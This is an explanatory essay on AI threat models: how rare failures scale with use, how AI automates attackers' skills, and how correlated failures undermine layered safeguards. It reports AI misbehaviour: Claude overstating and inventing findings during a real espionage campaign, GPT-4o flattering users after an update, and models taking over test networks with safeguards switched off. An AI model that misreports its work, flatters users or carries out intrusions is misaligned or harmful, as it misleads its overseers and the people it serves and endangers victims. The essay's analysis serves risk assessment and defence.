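Greater use can also make the worst failure worse, by an amount that depends on how damage is distributed across failures. If severe failures become exponentially rarer as damage increases, the worst of a billion failures will typically be only about one and a half times as bad as the worst of a million. If the chance of damage greater than s instead falls in proportion to 1/s, as with some heavy-tailed risks, the worst of a billion will typically be about a thousand times as bad as the worst of a million. Jones et al. and Angell et al. measured how often models fail, not how much damage follows, so we can't determine from their results which distribution is closer to the truth.

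The formula assumes that failures are independent, so it does not cover failures that coincide. A thousand hospitals can borrow staff from one another and postpone operations if each loses its AI system on a different day, but they may not cope if they all lose it on the same morning. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is n × p × h if h is an average over failures that happened one at a time. That estimate is much too low when a shared cause makes the failures coincide.

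For harms that accumulate, multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives only a count of incidents. If one conversation in 10,000 leaves someone a little less able to make their own decisions, a billion conversations a day will have this effect about 36 million times a year. That count doesn't show whether people recover within a week or whether the effects build on one another until they threaten something society depends on.

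### Scale as a way to find faults

Heavy use also exposes faults, which gives developers a chance to fix them. At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-billion error takes nearly three years to appear on average. At a billion a day, it takes one day. If the developer needs a month to notice and repair the fault, the product makes about 30 errors in the meantime. When each error does little damage, this process does little harm overall and finds problems that no laboratory could have found, but it doesn't help when one error is enough to cause a catastrophe.

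Jones and colleagues suggest a way to get some of the benefit without waiting for an error. After release, a developer could keep measuring how likely real queries are to elicit misbehavior. It could use the highest probabilities to judge how close the model is to misbehaving, and their trend to estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. The developer could then patch the fault before anyone triggers it, as long as the dangerous queries resemble those already seen.

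A gradual release works on the same principle. Suppose a developer gives a model 1% of its eventual traffic, ten million requests a day, and sees no failure for a month. By the rule of three, 300 million clean trials rule out failure rates above one in 100 million, which still allows up to ten failures a day at full use. The early users may also be unusually safe. Google first released its Gemini 4 Carbon model only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, as Rijo reports, and their requests presumably differ from those of cyber criminals.

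Fixing faults as they appear also works slowly if there are many of them. If a failure rate of one in a billion comes from a single fault, one repair eliminates it, but if it comes from a thousand unrelated faults with a rate of one in a trillion each, one repair lowers it by only a tenth of a percent. Developers may not have long to find and repair the faults, because they keep replacing the model. Google released Gemini 4 Argon only 15 days before it announced Carbon. A long record without failures for one model is only indirect evidence about its successor.

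Finally, a developer has to learn of a fault before it can fix it. Customers will complain when an assistant books the wrong flight, but a person who gets instructions for a weapon on the nine-thousandth attempt will keep quiet. A company that runs the model on its own computers might notice the earlier attempts in its records and block the account. If the person has downloaded an open model, like the five that Angell and colleagues tested, its developer sees none of the attempts and can't repair the copy.

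## Automating the skills that attackers already have

A person who gets dangerous instructions from a downloaded model may still be unable to follow them. Most serious attacks take skills that few people have, and most of those few don't want to hurt anyone. AI could weaken this protection by doing the skilled work for anyone who asks. Written out as a threat model, the argument has four steps:

1. Some harms are rare because few people are both able and willing to cause them.
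2. AI supplies the ability cheaply.
3. Defences don't improve as fast.
4. Attacks become more frequent or more damaging.

Human experts already have every skill involved, so AI doesn't have to surpass them as long as it costs less and is available to people they would turn away.

Suppose 10,000 people would hold a hospital's computers to ransom, but only 100 of them know how. If AI gives half of the 10,000 the skill, the number of potential attackers rises 50-fold to 5,000. The increase is much smaller if something else is also scarce. An extortionist also has to collect the money without getting caught, and if only 300 of the 10,000 can do that, including the original 100, AI can at most triple the number of attackers by teaching people to hack. The argument that AI will greatly increase the number of attackers therefore depends on skill being the tightest constraint, which may be true of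 some attacks but not others.

This looks at least partly true for cyberattacks. The journalist Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects an unprecedented rise in incidents because organisations have long tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. Organisations could tolerate them without serious consequences only because few attackers had the time to look. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that attackers' speed, scale and efficiency will change, but probably not their goals.

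### How much of the work AI can do

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude models to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from one stage to the next. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

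The group relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers already use, so the campaign needed no new kind of attack. AI increased how much each operator could do. If people still do a share f of the work, each person can carry out up to 1/f times as many attacks as before. Automating 80% of the work allows five times as many, and automating 90% allows ten times as many. Going from 90% to 99% would allow another tenfold increase, so even a small amount of remaining human work greatly limits the number of attacks.

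The operators' remaining work included checking everything Claude reported, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The group was professional and well funded, so its campaign is good evidence that AI multiplies the labour of skilled attackers, but weak evidence that it can replace their skill. Anthropic predicted at the time that less experienced groups might now be able to run such campaigns too.

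A year later the prediction looked more accurate. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers had taken software meant for authorised security testing and connected it to cheap open models or to illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without it, and it cost little to run at scale. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups used it.

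### Breaking into a network for $168

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far they can get without human help by building simulated company networks and having models try to take them over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step takeover of a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

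The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

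| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success was not a fluke. At 95% confidence, they rule out a true success rate below about 78% on this network under these conditions, by the same reasoning as for a clean test.

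Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. It had also given them more access to internal systems than it intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. It had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders.

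The missing security team probably matters most. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step of an attack, an attacker stays hidden through 32 steps only 19% of the time. If the chance is 10% a step, that falls to 3%. The NCSC found that the AI attacks it had seen were easy to detect, though it warned that future software might be stealthier. The accidental head start matters less, because getting the first foothold is often easy. Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

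Tests on real software and hardware gave less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the company's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite.

Good human penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, already devise new attacks, so an AI that does the same is automating an existing skill. Tests have now shown that AI can do this. The institute saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. It thinks its results support rating both models "Critical" for cyber ability, a rating OpenAI gives a model that can, for example, carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The argument therefore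 meets the strict definition of an expected-capability threat model, at least for networks that nobody is watching. At the start of 2026, the argument would have had to rely on a trend, and Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be well above that trend.

The attackers also need a model that won't refuse to help them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and reserves a more permissive version for security professionals it has vetted. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the security engineer Eric Rescorla considers such safeguards modestly effective. They don't restrict open models, which people can run and retrain as they like. In 2025 the best open models were six to ten months behind the leading ones in cyber skill, and the AI Security Institute has since measured a smaller gap. If open models stay no more than ten months behind, one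 that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did will be available by about September 2027. The institute cautions that it can't tell from its measurements whether open models will match the large jumps that leading models have made since February 2026.

### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

If AI is making attacks easier, we should see the effects outside the laboratory. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

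VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 recorded flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222, so the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of recorded flaws does. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a similar finding from Google, that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%.

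Neither number measures how many people were harmed, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. The share for 2026 could also still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn. However, most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and finding one is the first step towards fixing it. Poireault reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) that, as of July, attackers had used only about 1% of the vulnerabilities AI had discovered, and that a VulnCheck researcher had concluded AI was so far helping research more than exploitation.

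British officials reported something similar until recently. In early November, they had not yet seen exploitation rise as much as discoveries had. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true if AI-assisted attacks are still a small part of the total, or if attackers are partly replacing old methods with new ones. The fourth step of the argument therefore has some support, but much less than the second.

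Fixing flaws has proved slower than finding them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models so that they can secure important software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore fixed, though that share should rise as maintainers work through the reports. VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with only about 0.5% of the year's recorded vulnerabilities.

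Large suppliers are fixing flaws much faster. Horne said that some now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack.

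### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraud fits the first step of the argument well, because a swindler who talks to victims one at a time soon runs out of time. If a conversation costs $5 of a person's time and brings in $1,000 when it works, the swindler must fool one person in 200 to break even. If AI can hold the same conversation for five cents, one in 20,000 is enough. Rescorla judges that existing models can produce convincing fake content, and that nobody can reliably detect much of it.

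For political influence, the first step is more doubtful. Governments and parties could always hire people to write propaganda, and readers have limited attention for it. A campaign that can write a million articles instead of a thousand still has to get people to read and believe them. Existing channels will carry the material once someone has made it, as Rescorla points out, but they also carry everyone else's. Automation would make more difference if it let a campaign hold long personal conversations with millions of people, which no staff of writers could do.

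### Biology

The supply-of-skill argument is most frightening when applied to biological weapons, where a single attack could kill a great many people. But the best experiment in this area went against it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

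The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect from those models. If AI had turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, a trial of this size would have shown it. But it could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI doubled the share of successful novices from 10% to 20%, a trial with two groups of about 76 people would fail to find a significant difference nearly 60% of the time.

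The result also suggests that the second step can fail even when a model has the relevant scientific knowledge. Laboratory work requires hands-on skill, and a novice may not notice what went wrong or be able to describe it to the model. A network intrusion takes place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can do all of it. Strong results in cyber tests are therefore poor evidence of how much a model would help with laboratory work in biology.

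The trial doesn't show how much the models of late 2026 can help a novice. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but the clearest measurements of that improvement, such as time horizons, come mostly from software tasks. Newer models might be better at spotting a beginner's mistakes, or the practical difficulties might remain about as hard as before. Repeating the trial with current models would help to settle this. Testing people with some laboratory training would also help, because they can already do the manual work and so may gain more than novices.

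### When defenders have the same labour

Defenders can use the same AI, and they have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, many of them can look for flaws in parallel, and they sometimes get the best models before anyone else. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects evidence that AI does help defenders. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI models did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks.

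Some evidence suggests that the supply of flaws can run low. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI tools before they tried Claude Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If other software could reach the same state, automated bug-finding would eventually favour defenders, because attackers can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed. Most organisations are a long way from that, and they also have to manage old equipment, passwords and staff.

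Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", as Martin reported in September. Attackers can tell whether they got in, and automated systems do well with such clear signals of success. A defender who changes a firewall rule may never find out whether it stopped anything. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon remarked that some board members would see little difference between such a shutdown and a real attack. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

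The arithmetic looks the same as in the espionage campaign, except that people do a larger share of the work. If people must do half of the defensive work, AI can at most double what each defender gets done, while an attacker who automates 90% of their work can get ten times as much done. Chismon doesn't think the imbalance has to be permanent, and the NCSC is building AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. But making autonomous defence safe enough to use is still an unsolved problem, and Rescorla also expects attackers to keep their advantage for some time.

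Standard good practice may be the best defence. The NCSC says it would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen, so much of the defence needs no AI. But some organisations always neglect it. If 950 of 1,000 hospitals are well protected, a human gang with time to examine only ten at random has a 60% chance of finding no poorly protected ones, but software that examines all 1,000 will find all 50.

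### Speed, cost and the number of successes needed

How quickly organisations install fixes is one of the main things that decide the balance. Publishing a fix often shows attackers where the flaw was. If attackers need a days to exploit it and an organisation takes d days to install the fix, it is exposed for d − a days. With N flaws a year, its total exposure is

N × (d − a).

Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers used to take 20 days to exploit the flaw, so that each flaw left it exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, each flaw leaves it exposed for 29 days. If the number of flaws also doubles, as it did in 2026, total exposure is nearly six times what it was. To bring exposure back to its original level, the organisation would have to install every fix within six days. Epoch AI similarly concludes that if abilities like those of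 the Mythos models become widely available, defenders will have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

An attacker who wants money will go ahead if the chance of success multiplied by the expected takings from a success is greater than the cost of the attempt. If a small company would pay a ransom of $50,000, an attack that takes $10,000 worth of expert labour is worth trying only if it works at least one time in five. An attack that costs $168 needs to work only about one time in 300. The real threshold is higher, because $168 covers only the use of the model and not the attacker's own time or the risk of prison. But companies that were once too small to bother with could become profitable targets.

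The risk also depends on whether one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose attackers try ten times as often, but better defences make each attempt a tenth as likely to work. The expected number of successes stays the same. If each success costs one company some money, society is no worse off than before, and the first victim's experience helps others find and fix the same flaw.

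A contagious pathogen is different, because nobody can recall it after the first release. If each serious attempt had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Defenders would have to keep the expected number of successes far below one, year after year. So even a modest increase in the number of capable people would matter a lot, and a trial that can't rule out a doubling is only partly reassuring.

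Most cyberattacks do limited harm because unaffected organisations can still help, as other hospitals can when one fails. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to disable many organisations before they could recover or warn one another. Cheap automated labour makes it easier to attack them one by one, but disabling them would be easier still if they all depended on the same software.

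## Many systems failing at the same time

Failures of several systems are correlated when a shared cause makes them coincide more often than they would by chance. For instance, one bad update can disable the same software at every hospital that runs it. The update doesn't have to make the software more capable, so a threat model based on correlated failure doesn't require any AI model to exceed its measured ability.

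AI systems can share a cause of failure in several ways. Many institutions may use the same model, with the same faults. They may use different models that make the same mistakes, perhaps because the developers trained them on much the same text. Or their models may have little in common but depend on one supplier, such as a cloud company, or on one source of information, such as a news feed. When many users depend on the same model, or on models that behave alike, people call this a monoculture, a term borrowed from farming. Very different models that share a supplier aren't a monoculture in this sense, but they can still all stop at once if that supplier fails.

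### Ten safeguards

Suppose a company puts ten safeguards between an AI agent and a dangerous action, and each safeguard fails 1% of the time. The action goes ahead only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is a negligible 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all ten together. Perhaps they all use the same language model to judge whether an action is harmful. Each safeguard still fails about 1% of the time, 0.9% by itself and 0.1% through the shared cause. The chance that all ten fail is

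0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009¹⁰,

which is almost exactly one in 1,000.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

Safeguards after the second add almost no protection. Safety engineers describe this with the beta-factor model, where β is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that all the safeguards share, here 0.1. With several safeguards that each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is close to β × p. The company can halve that chance by halving β, but adding an eleventh safeguard would barely change it.

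A tester who examined the ten safeguards one at a time would measure a 1% failure rate for each, whether or not some failures were shared. The company's incident records wouldn't help much either. At least one safeguard would fail 9.6% of the time if failures were independent and 8.7% of the time if a tenth of them were shared. Shared failures are more dangerous, but they would make the records look slightly better until all ten safeguards failed at once.

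The model is crude because it assumes the shared cause always disables every safeguard. If the cause disabled only six of the ten, the other four would still have to fail independently, which is very unlikely.

### Why averaging leaves a floor

Many systems are wrong by degrees. A bank's model might put a borrower's risk too high, or a trading program might value a share at a few dollars too much, and people often hope that such errors will cancel out across many systems. Suppose the error of each of N systems has variance σ² (its average squared size, if the errors average zero), and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, which is zero if they are unrelated and one if they are identical. The variance of the average error is

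(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Each system's error has two parts, one that all the systems share, with variance ρσ², and one of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over N systems divides the variance of the systems' own parts by N, because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The shared part is the same in every system, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and its variance stays at ρσ² however many systems there are.

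If each system is typically off by $10 and the correlation between any two systems' errors, ρ, is 0.25, the average of four systems is typically off by $6.61 and the average of a hundred by $5.07. Adding more systems never brings the typical error below $5, which is the typical error for the average of four independent systems. In general, averaging any number of systems with correlation ρ is no more accurate than averaging 1/ρ independent ones.

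### One model for everybody

Sharing a model can do harm even if nothing unexpected happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

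When two firms each hire one person from the same ranked list of candidates, the firm that hires later always gets the list's second choice. If it has its own list, its favourite may differ from its rival's and still be available. Under some standard models of ranking errors, when two equally accurate lists have different favourites, each favourite is better on average than the second choice on its own list. Separate lists can therefore lead to better hires than a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under this condition on the rankings and one other, there is always an algorithm that each firm does best to use whatever its rival does, even though the two firms make worse hires in total when both use it than when both rely on their staff.

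The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect one would pick the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. This is reassuring about normal operation, but threat models mostly deal with what happens when things go wrong.

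A failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had roughly 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company has since said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a trial with some users had shown good results, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

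The update changed how GPT-4o tended to behave without giving it any new ability, and so changed the advice that a very large number of people were getting in the same week. Nobody knows how much harm this did. The episode also shows an advantage of monoculture, because OpenAI could undo the change for everyone at once, whereas a fault spread across a hundred different models would have to be fixed in each one separately.

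### Different models, the same mistakes

When institutions use different models, the risk that their systems fail at the same time depends partly on how often those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. Pairs among the 71 models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

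Even unrelated models would agree more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But temptation alone can't easily explain why more accurate models agreed more. On the smaller leaderboard, when both models were wrong, two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only about two points. On the larger leaderboard, accuracy added roughly five points and coming from the same company added seven.

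Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to screen résumés. Each firm chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked its interviewees at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, and good screening would reject them everywhere too. But when one firm's model underrates a suitable applicant, the other 19 firms may all make the same mistake.

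Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at how similarity changes with ability. Good models agree a lot simply because they are both right, so a fair measure has to allow for this. If two models have accuracies a and b, then by chance they are both right or both wrong on a share

c = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions. If the observed share is o, their similarity beyond chance is (o − c)/(1 − c). Two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions, so a pair that matched on 91% would score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and so that it uses the probability a model gives to each option.

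One study divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The pattern held across the separate subjects in two large sets of questions, and harder questions explained little of it. In another experiment, nine models judged the answers of others, and all nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A company that uses one AI to check another's work may therefore miss mistakes that both tend to make.

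Even if better models' errors are more correlated, the models may fail together less often because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both are wrong 7.2% of the time. If their successors are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 2.6%. However, the second model is now less useful as a check on the first. It is right in only about 48% of the cases where the first is wrong, down from 64%.

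These studies used multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to tell whether two wrong answers match. Ordinary work can go wrong in many more ways, and nobody has measured similarity there nearly as well. The studies also covered only models released by 2025, but the more recent *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found the same excess agreement among 38 models on ten benchmarks. It used the other models' answers to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer. Even the pairs whose writing differed most agreed on wrong answers more often than this estimate predicted.

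### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Agreement is useful when what people agree on is true. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied both useful and harmful agreement among AI traders. They first gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainder across the 21 possible pairs of models. The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which is about what averaging two independent models would achieve.

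They then simulated a market in a single asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after another third. Some traders were AI agents and the rest bought and sold at random. As the share of AI agents rose, their uniform behavior, which might seem dangerous, kept the price closer to the true value, because they all noticed the gap and traded to close it.

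In a further experiment, every agent received eight comments each round falsely claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When every trader was an AI agent, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. With ordinary mixed commentary, all of the agents' orders had moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, only 68% of orders did so for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was worse than chance.

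The experiment demonstrates well that the same traders can stabilise or destabilise a market depending on their information, but it exaggerates the danger in some ways. The agents were partly following orders, because the comments told them to trade on the lower value. Each market had only one family of models, and Ross and colleagues ran each condition with false comments only three times. In a real market, a trader who knew the true value could make a lot of money by betting against the deceived agents, which would push the price back. The experiment is also weak evidence for the title's claim that better models create riskier systems, since it compared only three models.

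Ross and colleagues cite the flash crash of May 2010, in which trading programs moved together, as a precedent. American regulators later traced it to one large fund, whose program sold 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a speed that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and resold them rapidly to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

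The crash is partial evidence for correlated failure. Many programs responded to the same signals in similar ways, and each made the others' behaviour worse. But one unusually large order triggered them, and a very short pause stopped the feedback loop. Programs that run hospitals or power stations can't all pause as safely.

### Depending on the same supplier

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals, and the crashes led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand.

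The outage came from a fault in ordinary software, not an attack, so it is strong evidence that a trusted supplier's mistake can disable important services in many countries on the same morning. It also shows that such an event can fall far short of a catastrophe. Most organisations were working again within days, because the fault destroyed no data and they knew how to fix it.

Outages can also cluster without a shared cause. Suppose that large outages happen independently, about once a week on average. A given week then has a 0.4% chance of five or more, which gives a year about a 17% chance of including at least one such week. A run of outages is therefore weak evidence of correlated failure unless investigators find a common cause.

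Financial regulators are worried about dependence on shared suppliers. In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey. He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", and said that relying on a few outside suppliers made a system-wide disruption more likely (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). The FSB (2026) wants financial firms and their critical suppliers to be able to recover from severe failures, and warns that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in markets as a whole. In the letter, Bailey is more immediately concerned about AI helping attackers break technology that many firms share than about many firms' AI models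 making the same bad decision.

In the European Central Bank's *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote that operational risk could rise and markets might move together more if finance came to use AI widely and the suppliers were concentrated. By November 2026, these conditions looked closer to being met. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers among the factors that worsen operational risk. The accompanying study, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), found that institutions can share risks even if they use AI for different tasks, according to a summary in EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund that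 uses the same model to choose shares would both be disrupted if the model's supplier had an outage.

None of this shows how likely a joint failure is. The study recommends better data on who uses what and stronger oversight of critical suppliers. Some of that oversight already exists. According to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*, Britain lets regulators directly supervise suppliers whose failure could affect several financial institutions, and the EU regulates the risks financial firms take on from outside technology companies.

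Insurers have the clearest financial reason to care about correlation. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, can expect about 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the number will be between roughly 80 and 120 in 95% of years. If a tenth of the risk is shared, as with the ten safeguards, most years will bring about 90 claims, but once in 1,000 years all 10,000 clients will claim together, which no ordinary premium would cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not for an AI supplier's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. At the time, several large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

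### Using several providers

Institutions could reduce this risk by using models from different companies, or by each using more than one model. How well this works depends on what the failures have in common.

A backup model from another company helps most when a supplier has an outage or releases a bad update to one model. A clinic with such a backup could have avoided the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users by switching models. But the backup may fail at the same time if both companies rent computers from the same cloud provider, and a clinic that has never practised switching may find that it can't.

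Mixing providers is less effective against mistakes that models have in common. Ross and colleagues conclude that it doesn't address the main cause, because in their data two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. This is weak evidence, because a study with so few same-company pairs could easily miss a real effect. The eight models they list come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them contain only three such pairs. Kim and colleagues had hundreds of models and found an effect of two to seven percentage points. So mixing providers probably helps a little, but it leaves most of the agreement in place.

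Experiments have found that programs written by AI also tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a worthwhile reduction. It also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, where people most need a second program to be right. And if the instructions for all three programs contain the same error, all three will reproduce it even if they follow the instructions correctly.

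A buyer could do better by choosing models that behave differently, whoever makes them. Tieman and Markou suggest a way to find them without access to their inner workings. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately. Answers that share patterns compress better together. After correcting for the mix of characters, they compared the results with the models' mistakes on the ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that differed more shared fewer errors, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. Excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar.

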